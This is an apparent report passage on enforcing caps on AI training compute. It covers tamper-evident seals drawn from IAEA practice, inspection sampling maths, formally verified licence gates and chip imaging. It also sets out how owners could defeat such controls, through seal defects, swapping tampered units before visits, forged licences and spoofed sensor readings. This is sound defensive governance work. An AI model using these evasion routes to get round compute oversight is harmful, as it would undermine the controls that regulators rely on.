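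The US Department of Defense is paying for a secured GPU for use in the field. Its *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) lists a $4.8 million project called GUARD, led by the microelectronics consortium MMEC and the defence company Northrop Grumman, which aims to combine mature commercial GPU technology with proven protection concepts. MMEC's *GPU Unified Architecture for Resilient Defense (GUARD)* (2026), a fact sheet from August, still describes the prototype as yet to be developed. A military device also faces a different adversary from a compute cap, because its owner wants to keep an enemy out and has no reason to attack it.

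The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the study by Petrie and Aarne and has since opened a wider programme. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for Proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million, with applications due in March 2026. The programme mainly aims to let AI agents with opposing interests deal with each other safely. ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs* confirms that research on tamper-resistant hardware is also eligible, though there is no guarantee that any of the money will go to enclosures for AI accelerators.

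Tamper-evident enclosures could arrive much sooner than ones that disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, with deployment possible within one to three years. The commentary Forecasting AI Futures cites a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security that hardware able to withstand attacks by a state would take four to eight years to develop. It would subtract about a year for progress since then, with little confidence, and add three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres.

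## Seals, inspection and the chance of detecting tampering

A regulator finds out that an enclosure has been broken only when somebody examines it. The examiner has to arrive in time, know what an intact enclosure looks like, and be able to act on the result. Much of the experience with this work comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Ansari argues that, for AI chips, governments should aim for tamper evidence like the IAEA's rather than hardware that nobody can break into. Tamper evidence is easier to engineer, but it shifts much of the work to inspectors.

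### A seal and its records

A seal is meant to show whether someone has opened a door, lid or container and closed it again. It isn't meant to keep anyone out. Since the 1960s the IAEA has used a copper and brass seal about the size of a coin. According to the IAEA, an inspector runs a wire around the container, threads it through the base of the seal and snaps on a cap.

The seal is useful only if the IAEA compares it with its records, because an intruder could otherwise cut it off and fit another of the same type. Each seal has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces, and the IAEA records both before issuing the seal to an inspector. At the next visit, which may be years later, the inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. Staff there compare the markings with the record.

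The IAEA also has to control who handles the seals. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, a paper on Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, notes that operators may apply seals or remove them, but not both. An operator who did both could open the container in between without any outsider having handled the seal. The rule is awkward for Sweden, where workers will seal and unseal casks almost daily for decades.

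The slow trip to Vienna was one reason to replace the metal seal. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) explained in *The Process of Developing a New Passive Seal for Safeguards Use* that newer materials might let inspectors verify a seal on the spot. The resulting seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into its parts. According to the IAEA, the inspector checks it with a handheld reader and reference photographs, and the reader automatically records who attached or checked the seal, where and when. Faster checks would matter a great deal for a compute cap, because a laboratory that took a month to examine a seal could report tampering only after the 29-day run in the running example had finished.

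### How many units to inspect

The IAEA verified 26,000 seals worldwide in 2023. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators, each in its own sealed enclosure, would have nearly four times as many. Inspectors could check a random sample rather than every seal.

Suppose the owner has tampered with a share f of the units, and an inspector who examines a tampered unit notices with probability d. One random inspection then finds tampering with probability f × d, and misses it with probability 1 − fd. The chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − fd)^n, so

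P(at least one find) = 1 − (1 − fd)^n

| Share of units tampered with (f) | Chance of noticing (d) | Inspections (n) | Chance of at least one find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 300 | 78% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 600 | 95% |
| 10% | 1 | 29 | 95% |

When fd is small, a 95% chance takes roughly 3 ÷ (fd) inspections, whatever the size of the fleet.

This works rather well for a cap on training runs. If an owner frees 10,000 chips out of 100,000, the run takes 29 days and inspectors need 29 inspections. If the owner frees only 1,000, the run takes 289 days and inspectors need 300. Both cases come to about one inspection a day, because an owner who frees fewer chips is harder to catch but needs proportionally longer to finish the run.

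However, detecting tampering on the last day is too late to stop the run. To have the same chance of detecting it by the halfway point, inspectors would need to do two inspections a day, or four if they noticed only half of the tampering. Sampling is also very unlikely to catch a thief who opens a single enclosure to steal a model's weights. If one unit in 100,000 had been tampered with, 300 inspections would have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

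Inspectors also have to tell tampering from ordinary damage. If wear and careless handling make 1% of untampered seals look suspicious, 300 inspections will produce about three false alarms. Inspectors would expect to find the same number of suspicious seals if the owner had tampered with 1% of the fleet, so they would need a second, more thorough examination before accusing anyone.

### What the formula assumes

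Inspectors must choose units at random from a complete list. Otherwise the owner can avoid tampering with the units that inspectors tend to pick, or keep tampered units off the list. Inspectors must also arrive without warning. Suppose an owner who has tampered with 10% of the units hears of a visit a day ahead and swaps nine-tenths of the tampered units for clean spares. The tampered share falls to 1%, and the inspectors need 300 inspections instead of 29 for the same chance of finding a tampered unit.

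The formula also assumes that the fleet is much larger than the sample, but this matters less. If inspectors check 29 different units in a hall of 100 where ten have been tampered with, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is 97%, slightly higher than the formula's 95%.

The assumption most likely to cause serious trouble is that misses are independent. Suppose d is 0.5 on average. Inspectors might overlook half of the tampered units at random, in which case 600 inspections restore the 95% chance of a find. Or there might be an even chance that the owner knows of a defect in the seal that the inspectors don't know about. In that case, d is near zero for every unit if the owner knows of a defect, and 1 otherwise. Then 300 inspections have only a 48% chance of a find, and no number of inspections can raise it much above 50%.

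Such a defect is a class break in the seal. If it reduced d to 0.001 and the owner had tampered with 1% of the units, inspectors would need about 300,000 inspections for a 95% chance of detecting any tampering, which is three times the number of units in the fleet.

### Tests of seals at Los Alamos and Argonne

Defects like this seem to be common. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports on 198 seals, from cheap, simple ones to expensive, high-tech ones, many of them in use in critical applications. A team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had access to the seals and quickly defeated all of them using only low-tech methods available to almost anyone. Price was a poor guide to effectiveness, and the high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many of the simple ones.

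The result describes what skilled attackers could do to particular products more than twenty years ago. It doesn't measure how often working inspectors miss tampering, so it doesn't give a value for d. But it is a reason not to assume that d is close to 1 just because a seal is expensive or nobody has reported a problem with it.

Johnston and colleagues also found that simple changes to a seal, or to how people use it, could often improve it dramatically, but users almost never made them. The team called for better training as well. So d depends partly on the inspectors, who may catch tampering with a flawed seal if they know about the flaw and what to look for.

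A conventional seal has to store the evidence of tampering until someone inspects it, which gives an intruder time to hide or repair the damage. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), by Johnston, Warner and colleagues, proposed "anti-evidence" seals instead. These start out with secret information showing that nobody has opened them and erase it when somebody does, so an intruder has to recreate the erased information to hide the tampering. An enclosure that erases a chip's signing key works on much the same principle.

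Members of the team later worked at Argonne National Laboratory. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) reports that their group had by then assessed hundreds of security devices, systems and programmes. The group's sponsors included the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, so organisations that depend on seals were paying for some of this criticism.

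### How designers responded

*Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) describes how designers of nuclear seals began to involve vulnerability assessors from the start of the design process, as the General Physics Institute in Moscow had suggested in 1998. The IAEA already required a favourable vulnerability assessment before it would deploy a seal, but assessors had usually seen only finished designs, so a bad result could waste years of work. Designers used the new approach to develop the VOID-3 seal, an improved adhesive label.

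The approach costs more and takes longer. It can remove defects that assessors think of, but an adversary may think of others. The same would apply to enclosures for AI chips, and a regulator would be wise to pay for hostile testing before installing 100,000 of them.

The IAEA has since modernised much of its equipment. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the new field-checkable seal is gradually replacing the metal one. A new electronic seal was in use at eight facilities in four countries. Inspectors in Canada had used a laser mapping system to verify casks of spent fuel, and five facilities had laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a storage area and can be used instead of seals on individual casks.

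The same report puts the availability of the agency's electronic seals, digital cameras and other monitoring systems above 99.9%. This figure describes how rarely the equipment breaks down, so it isn't an estimate of d. The IAEA's announcement of the new passive seal explains how the seal's features make it hard to copy, but gives no figure for d either.

Using two different methods guards against a defect in one of them. If a seal fails to show that someone opened a container, a camera may still have recorded it. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved a dual system of containment and surveillance at a storage site in Brazil.

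### When inspectors lose access

Even a good inspection system works only as long as the state lets inspectors in. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States attacked nuclear sites in Iran. The IAEA stopped its inspections there and withdrew its staff for safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in September, but Iran declared that agreement terminated in November.

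Before the attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, and the IAEA had verified nearly all of it. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could not provide information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of it. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, but when the report was issued on 4 June 2026, it had regained access only to the Bushehr power plant.

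Inspectors use "continuity of knowledge" to mean an unbroken record of where something is and whether anyone has disturbed it. If there is a gap in that record, finding an intact seal later may not be enough, because inspectors also have to account for anything that left the site. A data centre would pose the same problem within weeks.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that if a state refuses to cooperate, other parties could presume it has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This puts pressure only on a state that wants to hide its violation, since one that violates the rules openly is already willing to be accused.

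### Cameras and repairs in a data centre

The IAEA says its staff estimate how long a state would need to obtain material for a weapon by each possible route, and inspect the faster and more sensitive routes more often. The shortest category covers routes that would take two years or less. The same method would suit a compute cap, with categories measured in weeks.

Between visits, cameras could watch the doors of the racks. The IAEA maintained 1,376 cameras at nuclear sites in 2023 and has begun using machine learning to reduce the time inspectors spend reviewing the images. But a store of spent fuel is easier to watch than a data center, because for long periods nobody should be touching anything there. At the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, technicians in a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would replace about 14 a day. A laser curtain across a row of racks would register each repair.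 Reviewers would have to match each alarm to a repair record and then decide whether the technician did only what the record described.

Repairs also complicate custody of the seals. If the regulator adopted the IAEA's rule that an operator may apply seals or remove them but not both, an inspector would have to take part in every repair that opened an enclosure. Where each enclosure holds one accelerator, the operator could keep sealed spares, swap the whole unit and set the failed one aside with its seal intact. Inspectors could then open all the failed units at their next visit.

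### Unannounced visits and sampled chips

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes arrive at short notice. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, the IAEA made 183 visits that year under a provision that lets it enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two hours. These were about 6% of its 3,011 verifications in the field. An owner with 10,000 tampered chips could hide some of them in 24 hours, but far fewer in two. It would also help if inspectors drew the serial numbers to check at random only after arriving, and if cameras had recorded what left the building that day.

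*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal by Yonadav Shavit for verifying AI training, relies on inspecting a random sample of chips. Each chip's firmware would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would examine the logs on the sampled chips, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced each fingerprint. A large run would leave fingerprints on many chips, so inspectors could detect it without checking them all. Shavit also wanted authorities to track chips from the factory onwards, because inspectors cannot sample a chip they don't know about.

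Those logs are trustworthy only if nobody has altered the chip. To check this, inspectors could take apart some of the sampled chips in a laboratory and compare their circuits with a trusted reference. This destroys the chips, but it could reveal tampering even if the seals had a secret defect.

In the earlier case, the owner has tampered with 1% of the units and there is an even chance that the seals have a defect unknown to the inspectors. The first 300 seal checks have a 48% chance of finding tampering, and another 100 would raise that only to 49%. If the inspectors instead took apart 100 random chips and noticed 90% of the altered ones, the chance would rise to 79%. This assumes that the owner physically altered the chips. If someone had only copied their keys, taking the chips apart might reveal little.

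Destroying 100 chips a year would be a small loss for an owner who already replaces 5,000. Interrupting work for inspections may be a larger loss, because a large training run often has to pause when one server drops out and the other chips are left waiting for its results. If each inspection stopped the whole cluster for ten minutes, the cluster would lose about 0.7% of its computing time with one inspection a day. With four a day it would lose nearly 3%, more than the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne thought developers would typically tolerate.

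Inspectors could avoid most of this cost by waiting for the cluster to stop by itself, as Meta's did about every three hours while training Llama 3. An inspector could name a server and examine it at the next interruption, as long as a camera or a colleague watched it until then.

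## Formal verification and whether the chip matches the design

Inspectors who take apart a sampled chip compare its circuits with a trusted reference design, but this helps only if the reference design enforces the cap. Formal verification can prove this for a small design. There is not yet an equally rigorous way to establish whether the factory built that design.

### What a proof consists of

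An engineer starts with a specification, an exact statement of what the device must do. The engineer then makes a model, a mathematical description of the device, usually from its code or the files that describe its circuits. A proof then shows that everything the model can do satisfies the specification. Software checks each step of the proof, because these proofs are far too long for people to check reliably. The proof depends on assumptions, for instance that memory keeps the values the chip writes to it.

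A test shows what happens for one input, while a proof covers every input at once, much as algebra shows that the sum of two even numbers is even without trying every pair. The control described earlier failed on one input in a trillion, and an attempt to prove it correct would fail at that input.

Klein (2009), describing the verification of an operating-system kernel called seL4, acknowledges that such a proof shows only that the program has exactly the same bugs as its specification. But people can examine a specification more easily than a program. The seL4 specification was a third of the size of the code and used simpler concepts, and the specification for a compute cap can be a single inequality.

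### A cap small enough to prove

Suppose a chip has a gate in front of its arithmetic units. The gate stores an allowance, A, which is zero when the chip leaves the factory, and follows three rules:

1. An instruction that costs c operations runs only if A is at least c. The gate then subtracts c from A.
2. A licence with a valid signature and an unused number adds a fixed amount, L, to A. The gate then records the number as used.
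3. Anything else leaves A unchanged and does no work.

Let W be the total work the chip has done and G the sum of the allowances it has received. The specification is that W never exceeds G. The chip doesn't have to store W or G, since only the proof uses them.

The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false:

W + A = G, and A ≥ 0

At the start, all three quantities are zero, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds before some step. If an instruction runs, W rises by c and A falls by c, so their sum stays the same, and A stays at or above zero because it was at least c. If the gate accepts a licence, A and G both rise by L. If the gate refuses a request, nothing changes. The invariant therefore holds after the step, and by induction after any number of steps in any order. Since W = G − A and A is never negative, W never exceeds G.

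Suppose the first rule instead let instructions run until the allowance, A, reached zero. A chip with 40 operations left could then start an instruction that uses 100, which would take A to −60. The proof would fail at that step, and the designer could use the failure to locate the mistake. In a circuit that cannot represent negative numbers, the subtraction would wrap around to a very large allowance, so the chip could exceed its cap by far more than 60 operations.

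### A counter that runs out of room

The proof above treats A as an ordinary whole number of any size, but a real counter has a fixed number of bits. A 64-bit counter holds values up to about 1.8×10^19 and then wraps round to zero. A chip that performs 2×10^15 operations per second, about what an H100 can reach in low-precision arithmetic, would get there in

2^64 ÷ (2×10^15) ≈ 9,200 seconds, or about 2.6 hours.

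If such a chip counted single operations upwards and had to halt at 10^21, it would never halt, because its counter could not hold that number. An hour-long test would not reveal the fault. The gate counts down instead, and an owner who installed a valid one-day licence would lose part of it. For a chip in the running example, that licence is worth about 3.5×10^19 operations, nearly twice what the counter can hold.

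A model with 64-bit arithmetic would expose both errors, since W + A would no longer equal G after the wrap. Once found, the problem is easy to fix by counting in millions of operations and rounding each charge up. The counter would then last about 290 years at the same speed.

### What the proof takes for granted

Even with the counter repaired, the inequality protects a regulator only under several assumptions:

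- Every operation passes the gate. If one group of arithmetic units receives instructions by another route, its work never reaches the counter. The proof remains valid for the model, but the model no longer describes the chip.
- The allowance survives power loss. If the chip does an hour's work and loses power before it saves the lower allowance, it gets that hour back at restart. The gate therefore has to save each deduction before the work begins. Saving after every instruction would be too slow, but the gate could set aside an hour's allowance at a time, and an outage would then cost the owner at most an hour.
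- Licence numbers never repeat, and the gate never forgets which ones it has accepted. In a scheme based on nonces, a faulty random number generator could produce an old nonce and make an old licence valid again.
- The signing key stays secret. A forged licence raises G exactly as a real one does, so W still never exceeds G, but G no longer has anything to do with what the regulator allowed.

The assumption that the key is secret failed in 2017, when researchers reported that certified Infineon security chips, including those in Estonian identity cards, had generated insecure key pairs. Anyone with the public key and enough computing time could calculate the private key.

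### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. A guarantee processor could run the cap in one compartment on such a kernel and less trusted code in others. The kernel's 8,700 lines of C took about 2.2 person-years to design and write, according to Klein, and the proof took about 20. Roughly nine of those went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Klein expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six.

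Student projects and adapting the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it. Verification uncovered another 144. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of formal proof, because the first 16 came from ordinary use rather than thorough testing.

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts the cost at around $350 a line, or about $3 million for the whole kernel. It also cites a finding that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so splitting a specification into two independent halves would halve the total work. Designers who want to formally verify a cap should therefore keep it out of the large programs that manage the rest of the chip.

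The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009, though developers have since found small defects in every class of code that the proof left out. Although self-reported, this is unusually good evidence that proofs work and that the remaining problems lie in the proofs' assumptions.

Some of those assumptions would be risky for a compute cap. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs depend on about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code being correct. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that it runs within its normal operating conditions, and that other devices with direct access to memory, which often include accelerators and network cards, do not overwrite the kernel. seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the verified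 versions take debugging interfaces into account, and an owner with tools could try to use those.

### Security modules proved down to the circuit

The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works correctly. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) introduced Knox, a framework for verifying a security module's software and circuit together. Knox assumes an attacker who controls the computer connected to the module and can set or read every wire between them on every clock cycle.

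To show that such an attacker learns nothing extra, the engineer writes an emulator, a program that doesn't have the module's secrets and can only make requests that the specification allows. If the emulator can reproduce everything the real module puts on its wires, the module's output cannot reveal more than the specification permits. This also rules out leaks through timing, because an emulator without the secret keys could not reproduce delays that depend on them.

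Knox verified three simple modules. One, a token that generates login codes, had 2,950 lines of Verilog (a language for describing circuits) and 360 lines of code. Its specification took ten lines, not counting the definition of the algorithm that generates the login codes.

Knox could not handle the public-key cryptography a chip needs to check a signed licence, but its successor, Parfait, can. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) uses Parfait to prove that a certificate-signing module leaks nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows. The module consists of 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of circuit description. The proof connects the specification to the circuit through two programming languages and machine instructions, with a separate argument for each step. Checking the circuit took a computer 80 hours.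 Once the framework existed, its developers wrote and verified a second application in two hours and moved to a different processor in another two.

The signing module resembles the gate described above. It holds a private key and a 64-bit counter, and its specification states that it stops signing once the counter reaches its maximum. It also saves its new state in one indivisible step before it responds, which is the order a gate needs to survive a power cut. It produces 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 12 to 14 for two commercial modules. That speed is ample for a chip that checks one licence a day, but counting operations would need a separate, much faster circuit with its own proof.

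Parfait's proofs exclude physical attacks, such as measuring the module's power use or radiation, so they do not replace an enclosure. Athalye and colleagues also say that verifying high-performance processors like Intel's and AMD's would require new techniques. Zhao's (2024) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology addressed another gap by extending the definition behind Knox to modules that contain random number generators, which schemes with nonces would need.

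### Arm's confidential-computing firmware

Commercial firmware is larger and changes over time. Arm, whose processor designs many companies license, created a type of trusted execution environment called a Realm, which relies on firmware for most of its protection. Researchers at Columbia University and Arm verified nearly all of an early prototype of this firmware. The prototype had about 4,300 lines of code, and the proof had about 20,600.

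During this work, the researchers found several bugs, which Arm's developers confirmed. One could have leaked private data to the untrusted software that manages the machine. The researchers' article for USENIX, a computing association, says that readers have to trust only about 200 lines of specification to rely on the security result, and that the proof assumes an attacker without physical access to the machine. The proof also did not cover the cryptographic library that the firmware uses for attestation.

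The firmware has changed since then, and a proof about one version does not cover the next. Columbia Engineering's *new computing architecture protects sensitive private data* describes adapting proofs to updates as a challenge of the method. Arm's engineers tried to keep pace by verifying the firmware while colleagues were still writing it. *A Verification Methodology for the Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture* (Fox, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023) reports that they combined proofs with testing and with model checking, an automatic search through a system's possible states. Arm's product teams adopted the work. *Verifying components of Arm Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) applied another model checker, on the grounds that a single tool may miss bugs.

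If a cap accepts firmware updates, the parties who sign them could require a machine-checked proof that the cap still holds. People need months or years to write such a proof, but a computer can recheck it in hours. This check should have stopped a mistake like Nvidia's, when it signed a driver that lacked the mining limit, as long as the specification required the limit.

### Nvidia's firmware and the open roots of trust

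Nvidia already uses formal verification in some products. It writes part of its firmware in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, claims in its case study *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era* that Nvidia shows that its most critical components are free of runtime errors and that its root-of-trust applications conform to their specifications. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025) names two of the components: the boot ROM, which holds the unchangeable code that runs first, and a separation kernel, which divides programs into isolated compartments.

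Freedom from runtime errors, such as dividing by zero or reading outside the program's own memory, is the weaker property. A meter that missed half the chip's work could pass a check for it. The check would catch the overflowing counter only if the programmer had declared it as an ordinary integer, because Ada also has an integer type that wraps around by design. To rule out a bad meter, Nvidia would need a specification of what the meter must count.

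AdaCore describes the verified code as "selected GPU-adjacent RISC-V firmware components". RISC-V is an open design for processors. When this code calls a program written in another language, engineers can use SPARK to prove that the request is valid, but they have to test whatever comes back. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a dedicated security processor on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that starts from unchangeable code before any other firmware may run. This processor would be a natural place for a formally verified licence check.

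A government that distrusts Nvidia would want to run the proofs itself, which requires the source code. That code is public for open roots of trust such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. OpenTitan, which Google and partners announced in 2019, is a design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a block that designers can build into a larger chip, such as an accelerator.

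Publishing a chip's design lets outsiders write proofs about it, but someone still has to do that work. Parfait's largest proofs cover a modified version of Ibex, the processor core from OpenTitan, rather than the OpenTitan chip. The researchers replaced the core's multiplier, changed how it resets, and added their own memory and connections. Petrie and Aarne also point to zeroRISC, a company that builds on OpenTitan, and its work on secure boot with signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists developing highly vetted open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, and getting them into leading AI chips, as work to be done.

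### How far proofs reach into an accelerator

The Ibex core is a simple two-stage processor, whereas an H100 has 80 billion transistors and Nvidia changes much of the layout with every generation. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on the small processors inside Nvidia's GPUs appears to be formally verified. So proofs today can cover the parts of an accelerator that start it up and check signatures, and they could probably cover a licence gate. Nobody has published anything close to a proof of a whole accelerator.

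This is awkward because the first assumption, that every operation passes the gate, is a claim about the whole chip. An interlock can narrow the claim, since engineers then have to show only that nothing enters the accelerator without permission. The proof covers a modest circuit that can stay the same while the accelerator changes. But an interlock that treats the accelerator as a black box cannot observe each operation directly, so it needs another way to determine how much compute to deduct.

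A separate guarantee processor doesn't have to be fast, and its makers can publish its design without giving away the accelerator's trade secrets.

### Hidden circuits and imaging

A formal proof applies to the design files, but a factory could build a different chip. It might add a hidden circuit that refills the compute allowance when a particular sequence of data arrives. The chip would pass ordinary tests unless they happened to include that sequence.

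The most direct check is to pick finished chips at random, remove their layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout files. In 2023, researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy reported a trial of this method on four chips. One team introduced 40 small differences between the files and the chips, and the other found 37 of them. The three it missed were all on the chip with the finest features, 28 nanometres. This result is encouraging for a small processor made with older technology, but leading accelerators have much finer features and far more of them.

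Matching the images to the layout doesn't show that the layout matches the circuit description, the program-like text that proofs about hardware usually cover. Design software turns this text into a layout, merging and rearranging circuits as it does so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking a scanned layout against the circuit description as an open research challenge. Until somebody solves it, a verifier has to trust the design software or the people who ran it.

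The number of chips to scan depends on how the factory cheats. If it alters 1% of the chips, inspectors need at least 300 scans to be fairly sure of finding one, as with seals. If it puts the same hidden circuit in every chip, one scan is nearly as good as 300, because a method that misses the circuit once will probably miss it again. The second case is the class break that matters most for a cap, so a verifier would do better to spend its money on sharper images of a few chips.

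These difficulties favour a separate guarantee processor made with older, coarser technology, which a laboratory could image completely. But as with any retrofit, an owner can detach it more easily.

### Programmable chips and voting

Another approach, suggested by Petrie and Aarne, is to run some or all of the checks on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. The public can audit the configuration, and the chip's repetitive structure may make physical inconsistencies easier to find. The buyer can also choose among many configurations that do the same thing, so the factory can't easily sabotage the counter because it doesn't know which part of the chip will hold it.

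An FPGA is slower and bulkier than a fixed circuit with the same function. Its configuration must also be protected, since anyone who could load a different one could remove the cap without touching the silicon. Secure boot and attestation would have to cover the configuration as well as the firmware.

Verifiers could also buy guarantee processors from several manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and compare the outputs inside the device. Safety engineers use a similar arrangement to catch random faults. Suppose each of three processors has an independent 5% chance of containing a hidden circuit that can approve forbidden work or block permitted work.

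| Arrangement | Chance that cheats could approve forbidden work | Chance that cheats could block permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three must approve | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three must approve | 0.01% | 14% |

Petrie and Aarne note that buying from more makers may raise the risk that a single compromised processor sabotages the chip. Under a unanimous rule it does, which would worry an owner with 100,000 accelerators. A majority vote reduces both risks.

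The figures depend on the three makers being independent. Three factories in one country might answer to the same government. Three processors running the same flawed program will produce the same wrong answer, so voting does not replace a proof of the program. The circuit that counts the votes and opens the gate is still a single component from one maker, but it needs only a handful of logic gates, few enough for engineers to prove the design correct and then check each logic gate under a microscope.

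## Spoofed measurement: when a working device reports false inputs

The licence gate in the formal proof receives an operation count, c, for each instruction and subtracts it from the chip's allowance before the instruction runs. If c is 50 for an instruction that performs 100 operations, the gate subtracts 50, and the chip does twice the permitted work. The proof still holds, and the signature on the chip's next report is still valid, but the total in the report is wrong.

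A spoofed measurement is a false input that a correctly working device measures, signs and reports. The signature shows which device reported the number but doesn't show that the number is true. Sealed temperature loggers in refrigerated lorries have the same weakness, since a driver can keep the logger beside the cooling unit while the food at the far end gets warm.

An owner who wants to evade a cap benefits only from errors that make the chip seem compliant. The owner needs operations and power to read low, licences to seem unexpired, and the chip to seem to be in an approved country. A defence can therefore accept errors that make a compliant chip seem to break the cap's rules, although these errors harm honest owners.

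### Where the inputs come from

How easily an owner can falsify an input depends mostly on who controls the path to the sensor.

| Input | Where the measurement happens | Who controls the path to the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Counters on the accelerator | The chip's designer, through firmware |
| Power | A sensor on the circuit board or a meter in the building | The owner, for anything outside a secure enclosure |
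| Network traffic | A network controller or switch | The owner, unless the controller is inside the enclosure |
| Time | A clock on the chip, or messages from a time server | The owner, who can hold messages back |
| Place | An outside server that times the chip's replies | The owner and network companies, who can add delay but not remove it |

Operation counts have the shortest signal path, and Petrie and Aarne note that attackers would find it much harder to modify signals that stay within the main chip. The power-measuring prototype they mention takes its readings from outside the accelerator, so its connection to the accelerator also needs protection.

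Even an accurate power reading gives only a rough estimate of how many operations a chip has performed. An H100 that draws 700 watts while performing 4×10^14 FLOP per second uses 1.75×10^-12 joules per operation, so 10^21 FLOP takes about 490 kilowatt-hours. In low-precision arithmetic, the same chip can reach about 2×10^15 FLOP per second. If it drew the same power at that speed, it would perform 5×10^21 FLOP with the same energy. An energy reading can therefore set an upper limit on the number of operations, but that limit may be five times the true number.

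### Measuring on a path the work cannot avoid

Putting the sensor inside a secure enclosure forces the owner to break the enclosure before touching the sensor or its wiring. This doesn't help if the work bypasses the sensor. For example, a meter on a server's network port doesn't measure the data that neighbouring chips exchange over NVLink.

The sensor therefore also has to be on a path the workload cannot avoid. The power supply line is one such path, because no chip computes without current. The interlock, through which all data and instructions enter the accelerator, is another.

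Data traffic alone is a poor measure of operations. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each brings in 2n² numbers and takes about 2n³ operations, or n operations per number. That is 1,000 operations per number with 1,000 rows and 10,000 with 10,000 rows, so an interlock that counted only bytes could be wrong by a factor of ten on the same kind of calculation. It can estimate operations more accurately by also reading the instructions, because an instruction to multiply matrices of a stated size takes a known number of operations.

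If the verifier cannot interpret the instructions, the interlock could count every second that the accelerator is on as a second at peak speed. This cannot undercount if the peak figure and the clock are right. But the chips in the running example work at a fifth of their peak, so an honest owner would use up its allowance five times too fast. The regulator could compensate by issuing five times the allowance. An owner who then found a way to run at full speed would get up to five times the intended compute.

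### Comparing independent sources

Suppose a chip's counter shows 10^20 FLOP for a month in which an energy meter shows 490 kilowatt-hours, enough for ten times as much computation at the running example's efficiency. Idle chips also draw power, so the gap doesn't prove that the owner cheated, but an auditor would have good reason to ask about it. To hide the gap, the owner would have to falsify both readings so that they agree.

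Every comparison needs a tolerance, and a careful cheater will stay within it. If two untampered meters can differ by 5%, an owner might hide 5% of a 10^25 FLOP run, or 5×10^23 FLOP. That matters little for a cap on the largest runs, but if the cap were much lower, that much hidden compute would be enough for a whole run that exceeds it.

How much a verifier should learn from agreement depends on who controls the sources. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that the owner is underreporting. If the owner is honest, an independent meter always agrees with the chip's count. If the owner is cheating, it disagrees nine times in ten. When the two readings match, the chance that the owner is cheating falls to

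0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.4%

A second independent meter of the same quality would lower the probability of cheating to about 0.25%. But if the owner controls the meters, it can make them match whether or not it is cheating. The 0.1 in the formula then becomes 1, and the probability stays at the verifier's initial 20%, even with thirty more meters under the same control.

Who controls a measuring device can be less obvious than who owns it. Two network controllers may each log the bytes that pass between them, but the logs count as one source if the same management software collects both. A national electricity company's meter is independent of a private developer, but perhaps not of a state that has signed a treaty limiting its own compute.

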